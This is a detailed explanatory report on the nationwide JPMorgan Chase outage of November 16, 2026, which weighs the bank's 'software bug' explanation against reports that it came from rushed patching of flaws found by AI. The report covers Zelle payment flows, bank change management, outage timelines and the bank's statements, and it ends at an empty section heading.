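# The JPMorgan Chase banking outage of November 16, 2026 and the dispute over its cause

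## Bank systems, security patches and the flaws AI found in 2026

On Monday, November 16, 2026, a fault at JPMorgan Chase, the largest bank in the United States, delayed payments across the country. The bank blamed a software bug. A day later, a newspaper reported that Wall Street executives and a US intelligence agency had privately told members of Congress that hurried fixes for security flaws found by AI had caused that week's outages. Whether the two explanations conflict depends on how banks pass money to each other and how they change the software that does it.

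### JPMorgan Chase

JPMorganChase had assets of $4.4 trillion, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. It trades as J.P. Morgan for large companies and investors, and as Chase for ordinary households and small businesses. The outage was on the Chase side.

Marianne Lake runs that side. In her letter to shareholders in the *2025 Annual Report*, Lake (2026) wrote that Chase serves 86.6 million consumers and 7.4 million small businesses from more than 5,000 branches, and holds 11.1% of US retail deposits. Its customers made $7 trillion in payments in 2025, or roughly $19 billion a day. About 80% of the consumers who bank there call it their primary bank, so most of them probably receive their wages and pay their rent through Chase. Chase (2026) announced in May that nearly 63 million people actively use its mobile app. A delay of a few hours also affects many people without Chase accounts, because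 they pay Chase customers or wait for money from them.

### How a payment gets from one bank to another

Many of those payments go through Zelle, a network that lets people send money from one bank account to another within minutes. Early Warning Services, the Arizona company that runs Zelle, is owned by seven large banks: Bank of America, Capital One, JPMorgan Chase, PNC, Truist, U.S. Bank and Wells Fargo. Zelle's chief operating officer, Preston McCaskill, told Jones in an interview that the network handled 4.2 billion payments worth more than $1.2 trillion in 2025 (*Zelle’s Evolution in the Payments Landscape*, 2026).

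The best public description of how the network handles payments comes from a lawsuit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, sued Early Warning Services and three of its owners over fraud on the network. CFPB's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2024) traces a payment from end to end, and its account agrees with what the operator publishes. The bureau also described Chase as the largest participant in the network.

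When a Chase customer uses Zelle to send $60 to a friend who banks with Bank of America, the customer enters the friend's phone number and the amount in the Chase app, which has Zelle built in. Chase's computers confirm the customer's identity, check that the account holds $60 and look for signs of fraud, since each bank may pause or block a transfer it considers risky. Chase then debits the account by changing the balance in its ledger, the central record of what every customer holds.

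Chase now sends the order to Early Warning Services. A computer there looks up the friend's phone number in the Zelle Network Directory, a list that matches phone numbers and email addresses to people, banks and accounts. It then sends a message to Bank of America, which adds $60 to the friend's balance in its own ledger. The friend can spend the money at once.

The banks may still owe each other the money at this point. Bank of America has paid its customer because the network's members have agreed to do so, and the two banks settle separately. Early Warning Services' *Zelle® Person-to-Person (P2P)* (2025) shows two ways they can settle. One is ACH, the Automated Clearing House, an older network that processes payments in batches. The other is RTP, a newer network that settles each payment immediately. Bank of America (2021) announced that it and PNC were the first to send Zelle payments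 over RTP. According to the CFPB's complaint, the banks settle each day's Zelle payments by the close of that day.

Zelle carries payment instructions and never holds the money. McCaskill said in the interview that his company provides the messages between the banks but does not control the movement of money behind them. That design keeps the network simple, but every payment depends on two banks' ledgers, and a delay in either one delays the payment.

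Problems at Chase can also affect customers of other banks. If the friend at Bank of America sends $60 to the Chase customer while Chase's systems are having problems, Bank of America debits the friend, the directory finds the right account, and the message reaches Chase but waits there. On the friend's phone, this looks like a failure at Bank of America or Zelle, although both are working. Chase and Early Warning Services described exactly this pattern to the Associated Press on November 16, according to *What to know about the online banking delays affecting major US banks* (Veiga, 2026). Banks treat a Zelle payment as irrevocable once the customer sends it, so a customer who assumes the first payment failed and sends a second may pay twice.

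### Bugs, vulnerabilities and patches

A software bug is an error in a program that makes it behave wrongly, whether the error is decades old or came with a recent update. Most bugs are only a nuisance. A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware, often a bug, that an attacker could use, for example, to steal data or take over a machine.

A patch is a change to software that fixes a flaw, often a vulnerability. It can contain bugs of its own. Even a patch without bugs can cause trouble if another program relied on the behavior the patch removed.

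Who installs security patches depends on where the software runs. Banks rent some of their computing from cloud providers such as Amazon, whose staff maintain the underlying machines. An on-premises system runs on computers at the bank's own sites, so the bank's staff have to decide when to patch it, install the patches and deal with any problems that follow. The software may still come from an outside supplier, so the bank may be installing patches it didn't write.

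### How a bank normally makes a change

Banks call any alteration to a working system a "change", and US regulators expect them to follow a set procedure for it. In *Change Management*, a chapter from an older edition of their examination handbook, the regulators grouped patches with other changes and told large, complex banks to write a policy defining the term and setting minimum standards for changes.

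A change to a bank's systems starts with a written request that describes the change, the reason for it and the security concerns. Other people then approve or refuse it. Under one small bank's *Change Management Procedure*, the approvers receive an email with a link to the request, read the documents and record a decision.

Testing usually means first installing the change in a test environment, a copy of the real system that no customer uses. The Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS) has examiners ask whether a bank has a process for obtaining, testing and installing patches. The policy template in Tandem's *Vulnerability and Patch Management* calls for the bank to back up its data where needed, try the patch in the test environment and then consider a broader test group. It also suggests freezing changes before holidays and other periods when use is heavy or staff are few.

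After testing a patch, a careful organization installs it on a few machines, watches them, and continues to the rest if nothing breaks. Deploying in stages gives the organization a chance to catch a mistake that testing missed while it affects only a few customers.

The last safeguard is a back-out plan, a way to reverse a change that fails. Stephanie Goetz, in *Does Your Change Management Process Need a Conversion?*, lists back-out plans with coding and testing among the controls that a bank may leave to a supplier, though the bank remains responsible for the risk. In a very small bank, the plan can be simple. Wipfli's *Change management* gives the example of an institution with 20 employees and $100 million in assets that buys a new firewall and can plug the old one back in if the new one fails.

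Chase is about 44,000 times the size of that institution, which limits the comparison. The steps are the same, but a ledger that has recorded payments since the change is harder to roll back than a firewall, because the bank has to keep those payments. A large bank also runs many programs that depend on one another, and a test environment never copies all of them perfectly. Both are reasons to test more before a change, and testing takes time.

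### Why patching sped up in 2026

Until recently, people found serious vulnerabilities through skilled, patient work or with scanning tools that compared code with a list of known mistakes. AI models can now find them by working out what a piece of code should do and looking for places where it does something else. In this report, an AI-found flaw is a vulnerability discovered by such a model or by a person using one.

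Mythos, a model that the AI company Anthropic showed to a few organizations in April 2026 but did not release to the public, was the turning point for banks. Anthropic said that Mythos could find and exploit vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. On April 7, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest US banks to a meeting at short notice to make sure they knew of the danger from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions. *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (Bloomberg, 2026) first reported the meeting, citing people familiar with the matter. The chiefs of Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo were among those invited. JPMorgan's chief, Jamie Dimon, could not attend.

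Accounts of the meeting differ in details that do not change the message the banks received. Bloomberg's sources placed it at the Treasury, while American Banker's *Why Anthropic met with bank CEOs about AI security risks* placed it at the White House and said Anthropic executives attended. A source told American Banker there was "no rush to Washington" because the bank chiefs were in town anyway.

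Dimon's absence matters less than it might seem, because JPMorgan Chase already had early access to Mythos through Project Glasswing. Anthropic let the companies in this group use the model early so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. Microsoft, Apple, Google and Cisco were also members. Chase was therefore probably using AI to look for flaws in 2026, but its membership doesn't show what it found or what it was patching in November.

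Some people at the time thought the alarm was overdone. Jaret Seiberg, an analyst at TD Securities, told American Banker that he saw no imminent crisis for the financial system. Nitin Raina, head of information security at the consultancy Thoughtworks, called Mythos a product launch and expected many more models like it. He had the more practical worry that banks would now have to patch their old systems faster, when these were already hard to patch quickly.

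By autumn, security fixes were arriving in unprecedented numbers. Microsoft releases most of its patches once a month, and Krebs (2026) reported in *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* that the November 10 release fixed 1,093 vulnerabilities. October's had fixed more than 1,400. The year's total was over 5,100, and about half of those fixes came in these two releases, in the five weeks before the Chase outage. A year earlier, Microsoft had averaged around 100 a month. The company credits AI with much of the increase. In one case, Greig (2026) reported in *Microsoft’s Patch Tuesday surpasses 1,000 bugs for second month in a row*, a researcher using Anthropic's Claude found the only flaw in the November release that attackers were already exploiting, a weakness in the Outlook email program.

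Other counts are higher, probably because tallies differ in which products and dates they include. Muncaster (2026), in *Microsoft Breaks Another Patch Tuesday Record with 1235 Flaws*, gave the November figure as 1,235. Reuters' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026), citing the security firm Qualys, reported that Microsoft addressed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities that month, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025. Compared with Krebs's monthly average for 2025, the increase is closer to eleven- or twelvefold.

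These counts of flaws overstate the number of separate jobs for a bank's staff, because Microsoft bundles many fixes into one update. But an update with several hundred fixes changes far more code than one with 60, so staff have more to test. Microsoft's counts also give no information about the particular systems that failed at Chase, which may not run Microsoft software at all.

Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck told Reuters that researchers and companies across the industry had publicly disclosed 100,000 vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November. That total, around 310 a day, includes flaws found by people and by AI models and does not separate the two. Attackers were known to have used 1,363 of the vulnerabilities, or about 1.4%.

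Banks can't safely ignore the rest, because nobody knows in advance which flaws will end up in the 1.4%, and the known cases are a minimum. Publishing a patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old code with the new, work out what was wrong, and target machines that haven't been patched. CSBS has passed on to banks VulnCheck's finding from April 2025 that attackers struck about 28% of exploited flaws within a day of disclosure. A bank that spends a week testing the patch for one of those flaws is exposed for most of that week, unless it can shield the system in some other way.

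Ordinary schedules allow much more time than that. Tandem's template allows 30 days to patch a medium-severity flaw and 90 days for a low-severity one. A bank that wants to run a patch through a full month-end in its test environment could need most of those 30 days for that alone. Even though the Outlook weakness was already under attack, the US cybersecurity agency CISA gave federal agencies nearly three weeks, until the end of November, to patch it.

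Companies patch the worst flaws outside the normal schedule. Yuval Itzchakov, co-founder of the security company A Security, told Reuters that emergency patches go into core systems within hours, "often without the full testing cycle". He said they also tend to alter parts that everything else relies on, such as the kernel, the innermost layer of an operating system. Itzchakov sells security services and was describing companies in general, but *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports a similar warning from former security officials, who said that pressure to fix flaws quickly raises the risk of downtime if the people doing it are not careful. A bank that skips the test environment for an emergency patch is betting that an outage is less likely, or less harmful, than a break-in. It can tolerate an occasional failure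 if it installs a few such patches a year, but at a few a week, even a small chance of failure each time leads to an outage sooner or later.

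## What failed at Chase on November 16, 2026

Chase customers had trouble banking from late morning or midday until the evening of Monday, November 16. Some could not log in or move money online, while others could not get cash from an ATM or found their branch closed. Chase's public statements that day gave no starting time, so the times here come from news reports, their time stamps and the bank's posts on X. All times are Eastern.

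### The day by the clock

Complaints about Chase began on Monday morning and climbed quickly, according to Gioino (2026), in *Days after Microsoft and the FAA went dark*, a Fortune report. People sent them to Downdetector, a website that collects users' reports of trouble with online services. Gioino doesn't say what time the first complaints came in.

Chase first acknowledged the problem at about 12:48 p.m., when its support account on X told a customer that the bank was working to resolve an issue with online banking. Inquisitr's *Chase works to fix online banking issue as reports pass 3,400* (2026) reproduced the reply without a time, but X encodes the posting time in each post's ID, and this reply's ID gives 12:48. The customer had complained before that, so the fault must have started earlier.

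Inquisitr also cited the San Francisco Chronicle, which reported that the number of Chase outage reports passed 3,400 soon after 10 a.m. The Chronicle probably meant Pacific time, which would be soon after 1 p.m. in New York. Gioino gives nearly 4,500 reports shortly after 1:30 p.m. If the Chronicle had meant Eastern time, the number would have risen sharply before 10 a.m. and then changed little for more than three hours.

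The cause was still unclear to reporters at 1:38 p.m., according to Silverman and Skinner's (2026) *Are Chase, Wells Fargo down?* in Newsweek. Outage reports about Chase peaked at nearly 5,000 around 2 p.m., according to a Forbes figure cited in Dina's (2026) *Chase blames a software bug for Monday's US online banking outages*. AFP's *US banking app users report outages from software bugs* (2026) also puts the peak around 2 p.m. and adds that reports then subsided.

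Gioino also gives a much larger figure of more than 20,000 Chase reports by 2:22 p.m. The 5,000 were most likely reports within one short interval, and the 20,000 a running total for the day. At 3,000 to 5,000 reports per interval, five or six intervals would be enough to reach that total.

Chase gave the press its first explanation around this time. By 2:42 p.m., TMZ's *Chase, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and U.S. Bank Users All Reporting Outages* (2026) cited CBS News as reporting that the bank had a technical problem, not a cyber one. By 3:06 p.m., Fox Business's *Banking users report trouble accessing online services* (Mack and Casiano, 2026) included the bank's acknowledgement of the problem. In a statement to several newsrooms, Chase acknowledged that some transactions were slow and assured customers that they could still access their accounts and funds, but gave no deadline for a fix.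 The Associated Press was still using that wording at 3:43 p.m., when it published a version of Bussewitz and Sweet's *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays* (2026).

Chase went further in a post on X at about 3:57 p.m., a little over three hours after the support account's reply. It blamed a software bug in its own on-premises hardware and said it was working to resolve the problem by the end of the day. Dina reproduced the post, and the time comes from the post's ID number.

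The final version of Bussewitz and Sweet's story, at 7:23 p.m., still described the repair as under way. An hour later, Fox Business updated its story to report that systems were coming back (Mack, Casiano and Curto, 2026, *JPMorgan Chase systems recovering following hourslong nationwide technical outage*). A spokesperson confirmed that evening that transaction processing had returned to normal, according to Free Press Journal's *JPMorgan Chase 'Resolves' Technical Outage That Delayed Customer Transactions*. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Says Software Fault No Longer Delays Transactions* (2026) also reports that normal processing resumed on Monday evening.

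Neither outlet gives the hour when processing returned to normal. Chase seems to have met its target, after a disruption of at least six and a half hours if the Associated Press report was current at 7:23. Neither outlet addresses the backlog, so it is unclear whether payments stuck since lunchtime had also gone through by then.

### What stopped working

According to a breakdown by The Hill, cited by Dina, 52% of the Chase complaints on Downdetector were about balances and transactions, 21% about web log-ins and 17% about transfers.

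These failures occur at different points. A customer who can't log in has not passed the identity check. One who logs in but sees no balance has passed that check, but the app has failed to fetch the account's details. A customer whose transfer fails may still be able to see the account.

Earlier in the day, log-ins were the most common complaint. This was the case soon after 1 p.m., and Gioino reports that most complaints were about website log-ins shortly after 1:30. The trouble may have spread from the log-in page to the accounts behind it, or more people may have been able to log in later, only to find that little worked. Dina gives no time for The Hill's figures, so it's hard to choose between the two explanations.

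The app opened for some customers, with a notice at the top: "Some services aren't available. We're working on them. Please try back later." Others described unusual authentication screens in a Reddit discussion that the Chronicle cited.

Apps from other companies had trouble too. Plaid, whose software connects bank accounts to budgeting and investing apps, told users that its own network was working but that it was having trouble connecting to Chase accounts. Someone refreshing a Chase balance in one of those apps could therefore have gotten an error.

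There is less evidence of problems at ATMs and branches than online, though some of it is stronger than anonymous posts. The New York Times reported social media posts from customers who said they could not use their ATM cards or finish transactions in branches. In Irving, Texas, an Associated Press photographer photographed a woman trying and failing to use a drive-up ATM at a Chase branch. The picture was published with Bussewitz and Sweet's story.

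The most detailed account of a branch comes from Long Island, in Ocasio (2026), *Bank customers, including Chase, Bank of America, Wells Fargo, reporting issues*, written for Newsday. Fred Schroback, an 80-year-old retiree, went to the Chase branch in Carle Place early on Monday afternoon to deposit a few checks. Four or five employees stopped him in the vestibule and told him that all of the bank's systems were down nationwide. Newsday also photographed a temporary-closure sign on the door of the Yaphank branch.

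In a Reddit forum for bank workers, one person wrote that they were at work but could not serve a single client, and three others said phone systems were down, according to Gioino. Customers told Newsweek that they could not cash checks, make withdrawals or get cashier's checks processed. The bank itself guarantees a cashier's check, so a teller must first take the money out of the customer's account, which requires a working connection to the ledger.

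These reports seem inconsistent with Chase's assurance that customers still had access to their accounts and funds. Gioino wrote in Fortune that customers described a wider disruption than the statement suggested. The assurance may have been true of most customers, who could perhaps reach their money another way if one failed, but it didn't help people at ATMs that weren't working. Nothing suggests that anyone's money disappeared. Chase did not tell Newsday how widespread the problem was, so nobody outside the bank knows what share of its ATMs and branches had trouble. One failed withdrawal in Texas and problems at two Long Island branches are too little evidence to estimate it. The Carle Place employees who described a nationwide failure were presumably repeating what they had heard from colleagues.

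In Chase's 2010 outage, by comparison, online banking went down on a Monday evening and stayed down until about 1 a.m. on Wednesday, potentially cutting off 16.6 million active online customers. But ATMs, branches and telephone banking kept working, according to the trade publication Digital Transactions.

The 2026 outage was much shorter and reached more parts of the bank. ATMs, tellers' terminals and the phone app are unlikely to break independently on the same afternoon, but they all depend on the bank's central systems to look up accounts. The fault was therefore most likely in a system they share rather than in the app, although Chase has not named the system.

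### How the fault reached other banks

The outage affected customers of other banks when they paid a Chase customer or waited for money from one. KIRO 7's *Glitch at JPMorgan Chase ripples across U.S. banking industry* (2026) quotes Chase's statement that other banks might have seen slow transactions "only to the extent that they were a party to a transaction with us".

Other companies' accounts mostly support this. U.S. Bank told reporters that the fault had not directly affected its systems but that its clients might face delays on Zelle payments to or from another institution. Bank of America said its systems were operating normally. Bussewitz and Sweet reported that Citigroup's were too, and that the problems affected Chase customers and people at other banks who were trying to deal with Chase.

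Early Warning Services, which runs Zelle, called its network "fully operational". Its spokesman said an issue at "the financial institutions", which he did not name, might be delaying payments for some of their customers. The company had a reason to defend its network, but U.S. Bank's description of the delays also supports its account.

The Federal Reserve's payment systems, including the part of ACH that it operates, were also running normally that day, according to the Fed's website, which ABC News cited in *Some US banks reporting technical issues, delays with online transactions* (2026). With both Zelle's network and the Fed's systems working, the delays had to arise somewhere else, most plausibly inside a bank.

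A fault at Chase can delay Zelle payments to its customers. It can also stop customers from sending payments, because the bank runs the Zelle feature in its app. Zelle's operator made this point in July 2023, when account transfers, Zelle payments and bill payments failed at Chase for more than 12 hours. It wrote on Twitter that the rest of the network was up and that Chase was "in full control of the Zelle feature in their app", as Fortune (2023) reported.

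It is less clear whether Wells Fargo had an outage. For part of the day, the bank posted a notice on its website acknowledging "technical issues" and promising to resolve them quickly. The notice was gone by the time ABC News published its story. Wells Fargo did not confirm an outage to Fortune and had no immediate comment for Bloomberg.

The notice might have been a hasty way of telling customers about slow payments to Chase, or Wells Fargo may have had a smaller fault of its own that afternoon. Gioino wrote that it was unclear whether the two banks' problems had a common cause, and the next day's coverage included no later statement from Wells Fargo that settled the question. For Bank of America and U.S. Bank, delayed payments to and from Chase are enough to explain the complaints.

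### What Downdetector counts

Much of the early coverage treated several banks as down, largely because of Downdetector. Gioino's headline named Wells Fargo alongside Chase, although the article later said that the site counts complaints, not confirmed outages.

Downdetector reports peaked at 5,000, or about one for every 17,000 of Chase's consumer customers. The number of people who had trouble was almost certainly far higher, because very few people who notice a problem know about the site and report it. Everyone the Carle Place branch turned away lost service, for example, but most of them probably didn't file a report. Nobody can calculate the true number from the reports, because the share of affected people who report is unknown and surely changes once an outage is in the news.

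The site is even less reliable as a guide to where a fault lies, because users complain about the company they were dealing with. Bank of America's systems were working normally, yet complaints about it passed 1,100 by 1:25 p.m., according to Ocasio, and reached about 2,000 by 2 p.m., according to Gioino.

U.S. Bank and Wells Fargo each had about 1,000 reports by 2 p.m. U.S. Bank said the fault had not directly hit its systems, while Wells Fargo had posted a notice about technical issues. The similar counts can't show whether Wells Fargo had a fault of its own.

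The same goes for the breakdown by type. If two people have the same log-in problem halfway through a transfer, one may pick "transfers" and the other something else. The 52% for balances and transactions is a fair sign that many people logged in and still could not do their banking, but it does not measure how much of Chase's processing had stopped.

Downdetector is more useful for timing. A sudden rise in complaints is good evidence that something broke shortly before. The fall after 2 p.m. is weaker evidence of repair, because people have little reason to complain twice, and many others will have stopped trying once they heard about the problem. Chase did not announce its end-of-day target until nearly two hours after the peak, and normal processing took even longer to return.

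### Wages, wires and refunds

The Associated Press, Fortune and Newsday stories don't mention delayed wages, held-up wire transfers or duplicate payments, all of which could result from a fault that slows a bank's central systems. They also don't report shops having to refuse Chase cards. The complaints about ATM cards don't establish whether card purchases failed as well.

These stories appeared within hours of the fault, when few people would have checked their statements for errors, so they are weak evidence that everything posted correctly. Wages are most worth checking. Employers send most of them over ACH, and the Fed's part of ACH was working, so files sent through the Fed should have reached Chase. But Chase still had to add the money to each worker's balance. Fewer wages may have been due that day, because the 15th, a common payday, fell on a Sunday in November 2026, and employers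 usually move a weekend payday to the Friday before.

If customers sent a second Zelle payment because the first seemed to fail, they would have authorized both, and Chase would have no error of its own to correct.

The coverage of November 16 and 17 contains no record of Chase correcting accounts or offering to refund fees. In its post on X, Chase promised a fix but did not mention compensation. After the 2010 outage, the bank offered to refund late fees to customers who had missed payments because of it, if they phoned to ask, and Jamie Dimon apologized publicly. That outage lasted more than a day, so more people would have missed a due date. Someone whose credit card payment was due on November 16, 2026 could also have missed it, and would have had to take it up with the card company or Chase.

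JPMorgan's share price is also a poor measure of the damage. The shares fell 2.3% that Monday, to $338.21, according to Bloomberg figures cited by EconoTimes. Bank of America fell 1.8% and Wells Fargo 1.4% that day, so at most a small part of JPMorgan's drop looks specific to the bank.

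## Chase's explanation and what it leaves open

Chase explained the outage in a few sentences on November 16 and has added little since. The bank blamed a software bug in on-premises hardware and denied that the problem was cyber-related or systemic. Whether its account conflicts with the one members of Congress reportedly heard depends largely on what it meant by "cyber-related", which it never defined.

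### The statements of November 16

That afternoon, Chase described "a temporary issue related to a software bug in on-premise hardware systems" in a post on X and wrote that there was "no evidence this is cyber-related". Dina reproduced the post in full.

Joe Evangelisti, the bank's spokesman, gave the Associated Press almost the same sentence as the post, but Bussewitz and Sweet quote him ending it more firmly, with "it is not cyber-related". He also referred to a single hardware system, while the post used the plural. The AP was quoting other parts of his statement by 6:28 p.m., but neither of its stories includes the time of the statement, so it's unclear whether the firmer wording came before or after the post.

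"No evidence" describes what the bank's staff had found so far, while "it is not" is a claim about what happened. To make that claim safely, they needed to know what had caused the failure and that nobody had triggered it on purpose. They may have known that by Monday afternoon. The return to normal processing that evening doesn't show that they did, because engineers can often restore a system, by restarting it or undoing a change, before they understand why it failed. The difference in wording may also just reflect editing.

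### What "software bug" explains

The explanation is plausible because a bug in a shared central system could have caused the problems at ATMs, in branches and in the app. The recovery within a day is also consistent with a bug, although a bank with spare equipment could recover from a broken machine just as fast.

Only Chase has provided evidence for its explanation. Claims Journal's *JPMorgan, Visa, Mastercard Say Third-Party Vendors Targeted in Cyberattack* (2026), a Reuters story, gave the bug as the cause without attributing the claim to Chase. It cited nobody outside the bank who had examined the fault, so it adds no evidence to Chase's own statement.

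Chase also did not say what triggered the bug. A bug can exist in a program for years without doing harm until heavy traffic, a rare kind of transaction, an unusual date or a change elsewhere in the system triggers it. Suppose a program has always had room for a million waiting transactions, and nobody notices the limit until traffic exceeds it on a busy Monday. An engineer might instead have created the bug two days earlier by installing a security patch that halved the limit by mistake. The two outages would look identical to customers, and "software bug" would accurately describe the cause of both.

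An old bug and a faulty patch would have different root causes, however. The root cause is the earliest fault or decision without which the outage would not have happened. For an old bug, that is the programmer's original mistake. For a patch, it is the faulty patch itself, or perhaps the decision to install it without enough testing. Chase named no system, trigger or recent change, so its statements don't help to choose between the two. The bank also wrote only that the issue was "related to" a bug, not that the bug had caused it.

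In the Associated Press explainer published that evening, Veiga reported that the bank had stressed that the incident was isolated and "not related to anything other than a bug". Read literally, this version of Chase's account rules out a patch.

But these words are a reporter's paraphrase, and they appear under the question of whether the outage was a cyberattack. Chase was probably denying an attack, or a link with the failures at Microsoft and in air traffic control the week before. Read literally, the words would also rule out any bug, because every bug gets into a program through something somebody did. If a Chase spokesman did mean that no change came before the failure, the patching account is wrong about Chase. But a paraphrase is weak evidence for that, especially since Chase made no such claim in either of its quoted statements.

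### How hardware can have a software bug

"A software bug in hardware" is possible because every machine in a data center runs several layers of software. The lowest is firmware, the built-in programs that control a device such as a disk or a network switch. Above it are the operating system, then databases, and then the bank's own programs, including the ledger. A bug in any layer can stop the machine from doing its job, and manufacturers issue patches for firmware as they do for other software.

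EconoTimes took Chase to mean software running on hardware at the bank's own premises, which would cover all of these layers. "Hardware system" could also be a spokesman's term for something narrower, such as a storage unit sold with the supplier's software already installed. Knowing which Chase meant would help establish who was responsible, because the bank's programmers would be responsible for a bug in their own code and the supplier for one in the storage unit.

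If Chase's description is accurate, the fault did not start at a cloud provider such as Amazon or in Zelle's network, and it was not a purely physical breakdown such as a dead power supply. By that account, it was also separate from the previous Thursday's Microsoft outage, at least in the sense that Chase was not simply waiting for Microsoft to repair its services.

A bad patch remains a possible cause. Chase's own staff install patches on its on-premises systems, so a rushed patch could have caused a fault where the bank located it. This is only weak evidence for a patch, because an old bug in the ledger or a mistake in a routine upgrade would appear there too.

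### What "cyber-related" probably meant

"Cyber-related" can mean caused by an attack or intrusion, or it can mean connected to cybersecurity in any way, which would include a botched security patch. Chase's denial contradicts the patching account only if the bank meant the broader sense. Otherwise, both accounts can be true.

The narrow sense is much more likely. Bussewitz and Sweet, who had Evangelisti's statement, reported it as a denial of a cyberattack. Officials also seem to have been asking about attacks. Claims Journal recounts that, according to a person who spoke to Reuters, the Treasury and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, were calling banks within minutes of the first reports. They wanted to check that the problem was contained and not a cyber-related incident. A bank that had just answered that question might well have used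 the same word with the press.

Starks (2026) reported in *Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities* that James Walkinshaw, a Democrat from Virginia, told a House Homeland Security Committee hearing on November 18 that the recent outages "are connected to cybersecurity". His reason was that everyone was "frantically patching systems" as attacks increased. Walkinshaw was talking about the outages as a group and, in Starks's account, offered no evidence about Chase. But his reasoning shows how someone could accept that nobody attacked the bank and still reject the description "not cyber-related".

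At the same hearing, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin and the FBI's deputy director, Christopher Raia, repeatedly said there was no evidence that malicious cyberattacks had caused the outages. According to *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026), none of the affected companies or agencies had called its own outage an attack either. The officials can draw on intelligence that a bank doesn't have, but two days after the fault they were presumably relying partly on what Chase had told them.

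Blaming the outage on a bug does not rule out an attack, so Chase needed to deny an attack separately. Attackers often crash a system by sending it data that triggers a bug.

### "Not a systemic issue"

In banking, a systemic problem is one that threatens the whole financial system, not just one firm. Evangelisti told the Associated Press that the outage was a Chase-only issue. Accounts from the other banks, Zelle's operator and the Federal Reserve mostly support this, but Wells Fargo's notice remains unexplained.

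Bussewitz and Sweet nevertheless wrote of "ripple effects throughout the financial system". They and the bank largely agree on the facts. A fault at the largest participant in Zelle delays payments for people at many other banks without damaging those banks' systems, and whether to call that systemic is a question of wording.

More importantly, Chase has not said who wrote the software. If Chase wrote it for its own use, other banks have little reason to worry about the bug. But if it came from a supplier, other banks may be running the same product with the same bug, and may not have met the conditions that set it off.

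An isolated fault can also have a cause that several companies share. For example, two companies with no technical connection can each install a bad patch in the same week because both are in a hurry. Chase could then truthfully call its outage isolated even if it was part of a wider pattern that week.

### "Customers still have access to their accounts and funds"

Most of Chase's claims are about its internal systems, so outsiders can't check them. The one they can check is its assurance about access, which does not hold up well.

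Chase referred to "customers" without specifying "most" or "some". Its statement was false as a claim about all customers, given the failures at ATMs and branches, but it is still unclear whether it was true of most. Chase could settle the matter by publishing the share of log-ins and withdrawals that succeeded in each hour, but it has not released those figures.

"Access" is also ambiguous. A customer who cannot withdraw money until evening still has access in the sense that the money is safe, which is probably what the bank most wanted people to hear during an unexplained outage.

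In the post, Chase acknowledged only a delay, saying it was "taking longer than usual to service some customers". By Thursday it was using the stronger term "service disruptions", which it said "some customers experienced earlier this week", according to ABC News' *JPMorganChase, Mastercard, Visa report cyberattack on third-party service providers* (2026).

The people who drafted Chase's assurance were trying to calm customers and were not choosing each word for precision. "It is not cyber-related" and "a software bug" came from the same statements on the same afternoon, so their exact wording is weak evidence either way.

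### The stolen marketing data

On Thursday, November 19, Chase announced that attackers had targeted third parties that provide services to the bank. Based on its investigation so far, Chase believed the attackers had reached marketing data held by those vendors, possibly including some customers' names and email addresses. It promised to contact affected customers and offer them free credit monitoring where appropriate. It did not name the vendors or say when the attack took place.

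An extortion group called n0n had announced the theft on November 16, the day of the outage. According to a screenshot captured by eCrime.ch, a platform that tracks cybercrime, the group claimed to have records of how tens of thousands of cardholders had responded to marketing campaigns. Reuters looked at the data and found what appeared to be more than 16,000 customer email addresses, some with phone numbers and postal codes, and 124 email addresses of bank employees. It could not confirm that the data was genuine, and JPMorgan declined to comment on it. Radauskas (2026) warned in *Hacker leaks details of JPMorgan's ultra-wealthy cardholders* that the leak might expose holders of the bank's Reserve card to targeted phishing, fraudulent messages written to fool a particular person.

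Chase said that there was "no connection" between the theft and the outage. n0n published its claims on the day of the outage, but it must have taken the data earlier. The group posted similar claims about Visa and Mastercard the same day. Visa said that its systems were not affected, and Mastercard said that people could use their cards as normal. The data also came from outside the bank, and a marketing company would not normally need any connection to the bank's ledger.

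Chase's denial is therefore credible, but nobody outside the bank can check the order of events until Chase discloses the date of the attack. It's also unclear whether the staff who wrote "no evidence this is cyber-related" on Monday knew of n0n's claim. Even if they did, the statement could still be accurate, because it was about the outage.

### What Chase has said since

Chase does not appear to have published a technical postmortem explaining what failed, in what order and why, as some companies do after a serious outage. It also does not seem to have responded publicly to the Washington Sun's report, and Starks's November 18 article on the patching explanation includes no comment from the bank. In the parts of the Thursday statement that ABC News and Reuters quoted, Chase mentioned the outage only to separate it from the data theft. The patching explanation was already in the news by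 then, and the bank neither confirmed nor denied it.

The only later account of the cause is a remark by JPMorgan chief Jamie Dimon on December 5. He attributed the outage to a mistake in a software upgrade and said that it was not a cyberattack, according to CFi.CN's *摩根大通CEO戴蒙警告：匆忙防御AI威胁将致10倍错误* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site. His exact English words may have been different. If the report is right, Chase made a change before the failure that its November statements left out, and the literal reading of "not related to anything other than a bug" is wrong. However, an upgrade does not necessarily include security patches, and a security patch does not necessarily fix a flaw that AI found.

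## What Congress was reportedly told, and what bank chiefs said in public

Dimon's reported remark about a software upgrade came almost three weeks after a newspaper first published a similar explanation. On Tuesday, November 17, the day after the Chase outage, Jeff Stein reported in the Washington Sun that Wall Street executives and the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, had privately told members of Congress that attempts to fix flaws found by AI had caused that week's many outages.

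### The Washington Sun's story

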